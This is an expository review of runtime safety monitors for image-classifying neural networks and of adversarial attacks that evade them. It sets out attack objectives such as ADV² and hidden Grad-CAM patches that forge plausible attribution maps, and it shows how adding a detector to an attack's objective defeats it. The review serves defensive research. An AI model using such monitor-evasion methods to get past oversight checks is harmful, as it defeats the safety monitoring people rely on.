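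One of their examples has a layer with two units. Four training inputs from one class produce the pairs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The first unit ranges from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second from 0.45 to 0.51, and these ranges form a rectangular box. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts it if the units produce (0.45, 0.47), which is inside the box, and rejects it if they produce (0.45, 0.30), which is outside.

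Such a monitor never rejects an image used to build it, provided the network classified that image correctly. In experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, checking several layers took less than a millisecond per image. They note, however, that an input may not belong to the class even if its values fall inside the box. In the example, the monitor would accept (0.52, 0.45), although no training input produced those two values together.

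*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes several refinements. Developers can widen each range slightly to reduce false alarms, or group similar training inputs and draw a smaller box around each group, which leaves less empty space where unfamiliar inputs could be accepted. They can also allow a few units to fall outside their ranges without triggering an alarm. Some monitors record only which units are on or off, and reject a combination that differs too much from all those in the training data.

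In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on an object detector trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. Each unit's range extends about two standard deviations either side of its average, so some units are expected to fall outside their ranges even on ordinary images. The monitor counts these units and rejects an image if its count is higher than the counts for about 95% of a set of familiar images.

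The monitor rejected three of 100 new Cityscapes images when it checked the last layer before the output. It rejected all 100 images from each of two other driving datasets. One of these, KITTI, also shows a German city from a moving car, so the monitor probably reacted to the camera or the image format as well as to the images' content. It also rejected every image in which random noise had turned scattered pixels black or white.

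Optimized changes were harder to detect. Hashemi and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step and changes every pixel by a small amount. The monitor accepted 35 of 100 altered images at the weakest of three strengths, eight at the next and none at the strongest. These changes targeted the object detector, not the monitor, so the figures don't measure the monitor's resistance to an adaptive attack.

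*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) presents a monitor that provably raises no alarm on inputs sufficiently similar to its training data. In a laboratory test with a network that plots a route from camera images, the method cut false alarms by 80%, to 0.125% of inputs, while detecting about as many departures from the operational design domain. The proof does not limit how often the monitor accepts inputs it should reject.

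*Hack The Box* (2021) reports that attackers can also evade monitors based on activation ranges. But such a monitor can still support a safety proof. Cheng and colleagues describe how engineers can analyse the layers after the monitored one and try to prove that no combination of values within the recorded ranges leads to a dangerous output. If they succeed, no image that the monitor accepts can produce that output, even if an attacker designed the image to pass.

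This works only when an output is dangerous regardless of what is in front of the camera. Engineers might be able to rule out an extreme turn of the wheel for a network that steers a car, but they can't rule out the label "mailbox" this way, because it is dangerous only when the object is really a pedestrian.

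## Attribution checks built to catch manipulated images

Autoencoders and activation ranges compare an image with the training data, but an attribution check can work with only the trained network. In 2019, Susmit Jha helped develop two such checks, and both responded strongly to manipulated images in the published tests. A 2020 paper with Jha as first author claimed that changing a few pixels can often defeat checks of this kind.

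### Computing an attribution map

The simplest map is the input gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Take a linear model with only three pixels, which gives the label "stop sign" whenever the score

F = 3x_1 + x_2 − 2x_3

is above zero. An image with pixel values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the model labels it a stop sign. The gradient is (3, 1, −2). It would be the same for any other image because the model is linear.

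Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from black. In the example, the attributions are 0.6, 0.9 and −1.0, which add up to the score of 0.5. The first pixel has the largest gradient, but the second contributes more to the label because it is much brighter.

The two methods differ more in a real network, where a response can level off. Suppose an output rises by 2 for each unit of a pixel's brightness, reaches 1 at a brightness of 0.5 and then stays there. At a brightness of 0.8, the input gradient is zero, even though this pixel produced the entire output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the pixel brightens from black to 0.8. The gradient is 2 for the first five eighths of that range and zero for the rest, so the average is 1.25. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives the pixel an attribution of 1, which is the entire output.

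Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) credits regions instead of pixels. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, describe the steps. The last convolutional layer produces many feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of feature map k, then averages over the N cells to get a weight for the map:

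a_k = (1/N) × Σ ∂y/∂f_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and replaces negative totals with zero. If the score depends on two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where the maps have values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which becomes zero. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the maps often have only 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM can show that a network relied on the left side of a face but can't identify individual pixels.

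### Attribution-based confidence

Jha and colleagues presented attribution-based confidence (ABC) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. It measures how often a label survives when the monitor blacks out pixels that the network is sensitive to:

1. Compute the attribution A_j of each pixel value x_j, for example with integrated gradients.
2. Divide A_j by x_j to estimate how sensitive the output is to that value.
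3. Convert the sizes of these estimates into probabilities that add up to one: P_j = |A_j/x_j| / Σ|A_k/x_k|.
4. Make many copies of the image, choosing which values to black out with these probabilities.
5. Run the network on the copies. The confidence is the share that keep the original label.

In the three-pixel model, dividing the attributions by the pixel values gives back the weights 3, 1 and −2, so the probabilities of blacking out each pixel are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.1, and blacking out the second lowers it to −0.4, so both change the label. Blacking out the third raises the score to 1.5 and leaves the label unchanged. Only a third of the copies lose this pixel, so the confidence is about 0.33. An image with pixel values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 2.3 and keeps its label whichever pixel is blacked out, so its confidence is 1.

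Blacking out pixels at random would waste most of the copies, because most pixels in a photograph hardly affect the label. Jha and colleagues found that attributions on ImageNet are concentrated in a small share of the pixels. Their formal argument for step 2 ignores a second-derivative term. One conference reviewer questioned this but decided that the method made sense without the theorem.

The results on unfamiliar images were mixed. For a network trained on MNIST digits, confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 19% of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST and 26% of the letters in notMNIST. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject most of the unfamiliar images, but also 30% of the digits. Rotating the digits by up to 50 degrees also lowered confidence, roughly in step with the network's accuracy.

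Confidence was also low for most of the manipulated images. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method and PGD on MNIST and ImageNet, and DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet. The team also added printed-style patches to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They published curves of the distribution of confidence values, which makes comparison with other detectors difficult. A reviewer asked for a comparison with Platt scaling, a standard way to adjust a network's confidence using labelled images held back from training, and after seeing one still wasn't sure that ABC was better.

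All these attacks targeted only the classifier. Another reviewer warned that an attacker who also accounted for the attribution map could create manipulated images that receive high confidence. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are possible, but argue that attacking a network and its confidence measure together is harder than attacking the network alone. They are very likely right, but they did not measure how much harder it is.

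### Masking the most important pixels

The project poster *Attribution-Based Confidence (ABC) for Deep Learning Models* (Jha, 2019) supports ABC with figures from the masking study published the same year. Masking is simpler than ABC because it blacks out all the pixels with the highest positive attributions at once. The table shows how often Jha and colleagues changed an ImageNet photograph's label by masking the top 0.4%.

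| Images | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 33% |
| Fast gradient sign method, three strengths | 71–76% |
| PGD | 71% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97% |
| Toaster patch | 98.1% |
| Baseball patch | 99.2% |
| Banana patch | 99.7% |

The patch figures count only the photographs that the patch caused the network to misclassify, which numbered between 347 and 747 of the 1,000 for each patch. In a comparison of patch sizes from 25% to 40%, masking the same share changed nearly 80% of the labels on patched images. Smaller patches were easier to detect because they concentrated the attribution in fewer pixels.

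The network in the patch tests, Inception V3, normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so 0.4% of an image is at most about 360 pixels. The baseball patch covers 2,500 pixels. Masking about a seventh of it was enough to stop it from controlling the network's prediction. In the published example with a banana patch, the network went back to labeling many of the masked copies correctly.

The main problem is false alarms, as the first row of the table shows. A monitor that rejected every image whose label changed after masking would reject a third of ordinary photographs. If one image in a hundred had a patch and the monitor caught 99% of these, about 33 of every 34 alarms would be false. Masking only 0.1% reduces the false alarms but still changes the label of 18% of ordinary photographs. On MNIST, masking the top 20% of attributions also changed the label of 19% of ordinary digits, compared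 with 53% to 72% of manipulated ones, depending on the attack.

Here too, the attackers didn't design their attacks to evade the check. Jha and colleagues don't describe the check as foolproof, and they recommend that researchers also measure how well the wrong label from a new attack survives masking.

### Measuring how widely attributions vary

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps false alarms much lower by learning from examples of attacks. It computes the map by leaving out one pixel value at a time and recording how much the probability of the predicted class drops. Yang, Chen and colleagues noticed that these drops vary more across a manipulated image than across an ordinary one. They suggest that attacks push images into an unstable region near the decision boundary, where many small disturbances affect the result.

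ML-LOO measures this variation in attributions by the interquartile range. If a quarter of the attributions are below −0.001 and a quarter are above 0.002, the interquartile range is 0.003. Some attacks move the image well past the boundary between classes, where the class probability is stable again. To catch these, ML-LOO also computes attributions for units in the network's middle layers and combines all the interquartile ranges with a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 manipulated images.

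The table shows the percentage of manipulated CIFAR-10 images that ML-LOO detected when it wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary ones.

| Attack | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 99 | 99 |
| PGD | 98 | 99 |
| Boundary attack, which sees only labels | 99 | 89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98 | 84 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 82 |
| JSMA, which limits the number of altered values | 82 | 72 |

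JSMA is the only attack of the six that aims for a small L0 distance, and ML-LOO detected it least often on both networks. The interquartile range may explain this, because it ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the attributions, so five pixels with very large attributions would barely affect it. On the ResNet, a detector that uses distances between images in the network's internal layers instead of attributions caught 98% of the JSMA images.

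The detector's performance also depends on its training examples. Yang and colleagues trained a version on Carlini–Wagner images with a wide range of confidence levels. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 94% of new images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, but only 21% of those mislabeled with low confidence. Few-pixel attacks that stop as soon as the label changes tend to produce low confidence, so a detector trained for one style of attack may miss them.

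None of the six attacks was designed to evade ML-LOO. Yang and colleagues criticize an earlier detector, a neural network that examines attribution maps, because an attacker could alter an image to fool both it and the classifier. The same objection applies to ML-LOO, since an attacker with access to the classifier can also compute ML-LOO's scores.

Ye and colleagues built a detector that modifies an image using its Grad-CAM map and some added noise, then rejects the original if the network classifies the two versions differently. They report detection rates generally above 80% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They consider the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack sufficient to judge a detector, but the standard forms of both attacks target only the classifier.

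### Predicting that a car will leave the road

Attribution maps can also warn of failures that nobody caused deliberately. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitors a network that steers a simulated car. The network turns each camera image directly into a steering angle, so its maps show which pixels influence the angle. ThirdEye computes the maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients of 20 copies of the image with random noise added. In an example of normal driving, the map highlights the lanes. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the attribution has moved to the background.

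ThirdEye reduces each map to a single number. Its developers tried using the map's average value, its average change since the previous frame, and the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. They set the threshold to allow false alarms 5% of the time in normal conditions.

The test included 349 failures in a driving simulator. Rain, fog, snow and darkness caused about a third of them, and deliberate faults in the network or its training caused the rest. When ThirdEye used the change between frames, it predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, which the developers consider enough warning at 30 miles per hour. But only 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an autoencoder monitor that reconstructs the camera images themselves, predicted 75% of the failures, and 27% of its alarms were correct.

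The frame-to-frame score doesn't check whether the network relies on the relevant part of the image. As printed, the formula subtracts the previous attribution map from the current one and averages the result over all pixels, which gives the difference between the two maps' averages. If the attribution moved from the road to the sky without changing in total, the score would be zero. The autoencoder version can register such a move, and it performed about as well overall.

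A later test was less favourable. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) reused the earlier simulations, with 265 failures. They matched the warning periods to each simulation's actual frame rate and chose the best threshold for each monitor. Two of the three researchers had also worked on ThirdEye. The table shows averages over warning periods of one to three seconds.

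| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

The ensembles are groups of steering networks trained separately on the same images, and they raise an alarm when the networks' steering angles differ too much. Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye about 105 times slower than the ensembles because it computes a map for every frame. So even for bad weather and faulty training, where the attribution check catches most failures, a simpler monitor did better. The experiments used no manipulated images, so they didn't test the claim about pixel changes.

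### Why a few altered pixels stand out

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares how two attacks affect the attribution maps of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The attack from Su and colleagues changes a few pixels, while PGD changes the whole image slightly.

The few-pixel attack drew the input-gradient map for the wrong label towards the altered pixels, while the map for the correct label hardly changed. PGD spread the attribution out around the object for both labels. The attacks differed more sharply under Grad-CAM, where the highlighted region for the predicted label stayed in place after PGD, although the label was now wrong, but moved either towards or away from the altered pixels after the few-pixel attack. Kotyan and Vargas show example images but give no counts, so it isn't clear how often each pattern occurs.

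A check might accept the label "dog" only if the attribution map shows that the network relied on the animal's face. If an attacker gets a cat labeled "dog" by adding a few bright dots to the grass, the map may highlight the grass, so the check can reject the label. With a PGD attack, the map may still highlight the face, and the check may accept the wrong label even if the attacker doesn't know the check exists.

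A rough calculation shows why the dots are so conspicuous. Suppose the score for "cat" is 6 higher than the score for "dog", and an attacker has to close this gap. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each contributes about 0.002. If it is confined to five pixels, each has to contribute 1.2. Blacking out the four most important pixels, which are 0.4% of the image, could then undo 80% of the five-pixel attack but almost none of the whole-image attack. (Masking changed the labels of most whole-image attacks in the ImageNet tests anyway, perhaps because many of those images were close to the decision boundary.)

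This counts against a simple reading of the 2020 claim. If the attacker doesn't account for the monitor, changing only a few pixels is a poor way to get past a check that looks for concentrated or misplaced attribution. There is little direct evidence for this, though. Neither of the 2019 studies by Jha and colleagues tested a few-pixel attack. ML-LOO was tested against one, but its measure leaves out the most conspicuous pixels.

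There is also an exception that requires very little skill. As a reviewer of Jha and colleagues noted, integrated gradients with a black baseline can't give credit to a black pixel, because its distance from the baseline is zero. An attacker can use this. In the three-pixel model, an image with values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 scores −1.2, so it is not a stop sign. There are two ways to make it one by changing a single pixel:

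- Turning the first pixel white raises the score to 1.5. ABC blacks out this pixel in half its copies, and each time the correct label returns, so the confidence in "stop sign" is only 0.5.
- Turning the third pixel black raises the score to 0.6. Blacking out any pixel now leaves the score above zero, so every copy keeps the wrong label and the confidence is 1.

A real network is not linear, and black pixels alone might not change its label. The reviewer suggested averaging the results over several baselines, which would also fix this problem. Still, the example shows that changing one pixel can produce a wrong label with a high ABC score, even if the attacker doesn't try to control the attribution map.

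Some attribution methods offer a guarantee even against an attacker who knows about them. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) covers classifiers that make separate predictions from many random groups of features and take a majority vote. Suppose 60 of 100 groups vote for "pedestrian" and 40 for "mailbox". To make "mailbox" win, an attacker has to change at least 11 votes, and can only change the votes of groups that contain an altered feature. After a successful attack, at least 11 of the groups voting for "mailbox" must therefore contain an altered feature. When the attacker can alter only a limited number of features, *EnsembleSHAP* uses this fact to prove that at least a certain number of the altered features will be among those it ranks as most important.

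The proof does not apply to an ordinary network that processes the whole image at once. It also doesn't provide a rule for when a monitor should raise an alarm. Every image has a list of most important features, so the monitor still needs a way to determine whether the listed features belong there.

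## Images altered to keep a convincing attribution map

Neither of the 2019 attribution checks was tested against an attacker who tried to control the attribution map. An attacker can change the map as well as the label, because both depend on the same network and pixels. Several groups have manipulated maps since 2017, nearly always with faint changes to the whole image. How much their results count against an attribution check depends on whether the attack also changed the label.

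### Three possible results

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "cat", and a check accepts the label only if the attribution map highlights the animal's face. An attacker who alters the photograph could get any of these results:

- The label stays "cat", but the map now highlights the grass. The check rejects a correct answer, which is a false alarm.
- The label changes to "dog", but the map still highlights the face. The check accepts a wrong answer, so the attacker has defeated it.
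- The attacker chooses both, for example the label "bus" and the kind of map that buses usually produce. This could defeat even a stricter check that expects a different map for each label.

According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), the most common attack on an image classifier's explanations changes the attribution map but not the predicted label. Much of the literature on fragile maps is therefore about false alarms.

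Changing only the attribution map can still be dangerous if the label is already wrong. Suppose a network misclassifies a pedestrian as a mailbox because of something in the background. An attacker could alter the image so that the map highlights the pedestrian while the label stays the same, and the check would accept the mistake. But the attacker has to wait for the network to make such a mistake on its own.

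### Moving the map while the label stays

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. They tested attribution maps from the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values with those for a reference image. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 but had to keep the network's predicted label the same.

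The attack altered the image in 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changed the attribution map. One version reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, which made the most visible difference. A third concentrated the attribution in a chosen region. In one example, the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

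With random noise of the same strength as the deliberate attacks, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the noise mostly preserved the map's overall shape, and the attacks had a far greater effect. A check that depends on exactly which pixels rank highest could be unreliable even without an attacker, while one based on broad regions should be less affected by noise. Integrated gradients, the method behind both 2019 checks, was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

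Attacks aimed at the label can also change the attribution map. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) found that maps often changed substantially even when the attack failed to change the label. A failed attack could therefore cause a false alarm. Maps averaged over a Bayesian neural network, a collection of networks with weights drawn from a probability distribution, were considerably more stable. The tests used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

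*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents an attack that changes gradient-based attribution maps without access to the network's gradients or other internals.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The input gradient correctly measures how sensitive the output is at a particular image, both before and after the attack, but the network's sensitivity changes abruptly. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) points out another possible explanation, that the altered pixels may contain new evidence for the same label. In that case, the map correctly highlights them.

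### Why the gradient can turn while the output barely moves

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gained much finer control over the map. They could give a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat, or a map that spelled out a sentence. Their attack minimizes

‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h the map, h_t the target map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. The number γ sets the balance between them.

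The experiment used 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients. The predicted label never changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, but their attribution maps closely resembled the target maps. Results were comparable across four networks.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by considering all the images that produce exactly the same output. If an image had only two pixels, these would form a contour line, like the lines of equal height on a hiking map. For real images, they form a surface with many dimensions. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who moves the image along the surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient turns sharply wherever the surface bends sharply.

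A function of two pixel values shows how extreme this can be:

f(x, y) = max(x, y)

A ReLU network can compute the larger of two pixel values, x and y, exactly, as y + ReLU(x − y). At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so all the credit goes to the first pixel. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 to reach (0.50, 0.51), the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the credit goes to the second pixel. The contour line for 0.51 has a right-angled corner, and the two images lie on opposite sides of it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also switches all the credit, because the brighter pixel determines the output along the whole path from black to the image.

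Every ReLU network has such corners. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the output of these networks is piecewise linear, so it changes gradually, while the gradient is piecewise constant and jumps from one piece to the next.

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit for networks that replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

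A large β gives a sharp bend, close to that of ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle one. They showed that the gradient, scaled to length one, can change by no more than the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. If the largest curvature is 5, moving 0.02 along the surface changes the scaled gradient by at most 0.1. The curvature can't exceed a constant times β, so reducing β lowers the limit on this change.

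This suggests a remedy that requires no retraining. The original network produces the label, and a copy with softplus units and a β of about 1 produces the map. In the two-pixel example, the copy's gradient changes only from (0.502, 0.498) to (0.498, 0.502), which no check would detect. The drawback is that the smoothed map divides the credit almost evenly between the pixels, although the output depends only on the brighter one.

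In the experiments, smoothing largely recovered the original maps of manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps had some effect, but much less than attacks on ordinary maps. SmoothGrad, the method used by the driving monitor ThirdEye, gave similar protection but needed a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy of the image. ThirdEye's maps may therefore be harder to manipulate than plain input gradients.

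### Setting the label and the map together

In the experiments of Ghorbani and Dombrowski, the label stayed the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, changed it and controlled the map at the same time. Their attack, ADV², minimizes

−log p_t(x) + λ‖m(x) − m_t‖²

where p_t is the probability of the wrong class that the attacker wants, m is the attribution map and m_t is the map that the attacker wants. The first term is small when the network is confident in the wrong label. For instance, it is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. The second term is small when the forged map is close to its target, and λ sets how much the map matters relative to the label. No colour value may change by more than 0.031, or about 8/255.

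The attacker has full access to the network and the attribution method. The search usually works best if it starts with several hundred steps of an ordinary attack on the label before also targeting the attribution map.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. They tested four kinds of map:

- The input gradient.
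- CAM (class activation mapping), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that also combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
- RTS, a second neural network trained to predict the map.
- MASK, which searches for a small part of the image whose replacement with noise makes the class probability fall sharply.

MASK was the most awkward method to attack because it runs a separate search to produce each map. The attack alternates between updating the map and updating the image, and every 50 steps it replaces its running estimate of the map with a newly computed real one.

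In the main experiment, the target was the map of the unaltered photograph, so a successful attack changed the label and kept the map. The table compares ADV² with PGD, which attacks only the label. The distance is the average per-pixel difference between the maps before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Map | Wrong label reached, ResNet | Wrong label reached, DenseNet | Map distance after PGD, ResNet | Map distance after ADV², ResNet |
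|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The average confidence in the wrong label was at least 98% in every case, so a confidence threshold would not have helped. PGD alone also reached the wrong label every time, so controlling the map barely reduced the attacker's success rate. In a separate test on Grad-CAM, ADV² again reached the wrong label every time and reduced the map distance from 0.22 to 0.07.

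Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped by dividing the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in at least one. If two maps each highlight 100 cells and share 70 of them, the score is 70/130, or 0.54. They counted a score above 0.5 as plausible, which is fairly lenient. The average was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. For MASK on ResNet, the average was 0.65 with ADV² and 0.21 with PGD.

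These measurements don't include a test against a working monitor, which would have a threshold and a false-alarm rate. A check on whether the map covers the right object would probably accept most of the forged maps, since they look like the genuine ones. The results of the 2019 checks are harder to predict. Those checks measure whether the label stays the same when the most important pixels are blacked out, which ADV² doesn't try to ensure.

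The attack also worked on a competition-winning skin-cancer classifier, with overlap scores above 0.62 for all four methods. A doctor checking the map to see whether the classifier had relied on the right part of the lesion would have found nothing wrong.

A second monitor doesn't necessarily stop the attack. Feature squeezing compares the network's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy, made by smoothing the image or reducing the number of colours. One smoothing method initially caught 99% of the ADV² images made for MASK and for RTS. Zhang and colleagues then added this detector to the attack's objective, and the detection rates fell to 17% and 3%. The overlap scores hardly changed. So the same image could have a wrong label, a plausible map and a passing score from another detector. However, a different kind of smoothing still caught 52% of the images made for MASK.

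### How loosely the map follows the label

An attacker can change a classifier's label for an image without disturbing the explanation for that label. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that labels and explanations are partly independent, because explanations "only partially describe the classifier's predictions". The input gradient, for example, reflects only the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in the image, and CAM uses the features in one late layer. To fool either method, an attacker has to keep only the aspect it uses looking normal.

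One test used target maps unrelated to the photograph. Each showed a rectangle or circle of random size and position and was paired with a random wrong label. The attack produced that label at least 99% of the time. With CAM, the forged map differed on average by only 0.04 from the target shape and by 0.50 from the genuine map. Control over the input gradient was much weaker, with distances of 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the genuine map. In another test, the attack made the network assign the image to one class while the map imitated that of a photograph from a second class. It produced the chosen label every time.

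This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove that incomplete explanations are the cause. The attacker can also adjust 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, while a CAM map may have only 49 cells. Even a map that described the network much more fully might be forgeable.

Comparing several methods' maps of the same image gives better evidence for the conjecture. An image forged for RTS had a map distance of 0.01 under RTS but 0.20 under MASK, not far below the 0.28 that PGD produced. An image forged for MASK had a distance of 0.09 under MASK and 0.74 under RTS, much larger than if the attacker had ignored the map. A monitor that computed both kinds of map would therefore have a good chance of catching an attacker who prepared for only one. The survey describes a similar defence, in which averaging the maps from three other methods gives a more stable result when an attacker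 has manipulated one method. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could include every map in the objective, but they didn't test this.

They also proved that integrated gradients partly constrains the attacker. If the baseline is the original photograph and the attack raises the probability of the wrong class by 0.9, the attributions must add up to 0.9, so the attacker can't make all of them zero. The attacker can still spread this total too thinly to notice by changing the whole image, but not by changing only a few pixels.

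The proof is of limited use to a monitor because the monitor does not have the original photograph. It has to use another baseline, such as a black image, and most of the attribution then goes to the ordinary contents of the picture.

### A patch that Grad-CAM does not highlight

Subramanya and colleagues confined their changes to a square of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the photograph, usually in a corner away from the main object. Grad-CAM strongly highlights an ordinary adversarial patch, which makes it easy to spot. To avoid this, they added a penalty to the attack for any attribution inside the square, so that the search favoured patches that changed the label without being highlighted.

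This design also answers their criticism of the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues. The attacker changes only the square, so the cause of the new label must be inside it. If the map doesn't highlight the square, it has failed to show what changed the label.

The table shows how often the network gave the attacker's chosen label and what share of the map's total attribution fell inside the square. If the attribution were spread evenly over the picture, the square would contain 8.2% of it.

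| Network | Label reached, ordinary patch | Attribution in the square | Label reached, hidden patch | Attribution in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.3% | 37.9% | 94.7% | 3.2% |

Developers trained GAIN with extra supervision to make its attribution maps more accurate, but this did not protect it from the attack. On the three ordinary networks, hiding the patch from the attribution map made it harder to force a chosen label. When the attack only had to produce any wrong label, hiding the patch did not make it less successful on VGG-19. Fewer than one image in a thousand kept its original label, and only 2.6% of the attribution fell inside the patch.

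The attacker can also prepare one patch in advance and use it on new pictures. Subramanya and colleagues made a patch for each of 20 classes and tested it on photographs they had not used to make it. GAIN gave the intended label between 84% and 99.9% of the time for 19 of the classes, and 34% of the time for "cow". No more than 4% of the attribution fell inside the patch for any class. For "bus" and "potted plant", even an ordinary patch, made without trying to hide it from the attribution map, got almost no attribution.

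A monitor might flag a square that is unusually dark on the map, so Subramanya and colleagues made another version that shifts some of the attribution towards the opposite corner. The model gave the chosen label to 83.5% of the images, and the map became more uniform, with 15% of the attribution in the patch.

The attacker can keep the attribution map dark over the patch but has little control over what the map highlights instead. A check that only looks for a suspicious bright spot would therefore miss these patches, while a check that requires the map to cover the animal's face might still reject the image. Zhang and colleagues could control what the map highlighted, but they changed the whole image.

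Another attribution method partly exposed the patch. This method slides a small black box across the picture and records how much the score falls at each position. On GAIN, it placed 80% of the attribution inside an ordinary patch and 32% inside one hidden from Grad-CAM. The lower figure is still about four times the patch's share of the picture. A check that covers parts of the image and tests the effect may therefore be harder to fool than one that relies on Grad-CAM, at least until an attacker designs a patch to evade it.

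### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, and attribution maps from vision transformers may behave differently. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) examines networks with a backdoor, where an attacker has tampered with the training data so that a small trigger patch changes the label. The attribution map clearly highlighted the trigger on transformers but not on convolutional networks, and blacking out the most highlighted region made the attack on transformers succeed less often. This is encouraging for attribution checks, but the attacker had optimized the trigger to change the label without optimizing how it appeared on the map.

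*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) proposes more stable maps and tests them with changes of up to 10/255 across the image. The replication study *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) also uses PGD on the whole image.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) uses transformer attribution maps to detect manipulated images. Most CAM-related methods discard negative attributions, which are evidence against the label. Su and Luo keep them and compute the ratio of positive to negative attribution, which a monitor can use to flag adversarial images without retraining the network. An attacker could try adding this ratio to the attack's objective, as Zhang and colleagues did with feature squeezing.

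Attacks that change the label but keep the explanation also work outside image recognition. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports that such attacks produced the attacker's chosen labels on every dataset tested, including heart recordings, and kept the explanations consistent enough to pass an audit.

### Could a few pixels forge a map?

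Nobody appears to have published an attack that optimizes a few pixels to both change the label and control the attribution map. The successful forgeries by Zhang and colleagues changed the whole image. Shifting every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 0.031 of its range produces the same total change as moving about 1,550 pixels across their full range. The patch by Subramanya and colleagues covers 4,096 pixels, while the best few-pixel attacks for changing the label need 50 to 100 pixels at this image size.

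*eXIAA* (2025) comes closer in that its attack inserts features important for another class into an ImageNet photograph. The experiments vary the number of inserted features from very few to almost all. But the attack targets the explanation, so its main threat to an attribution check is a false alarm.

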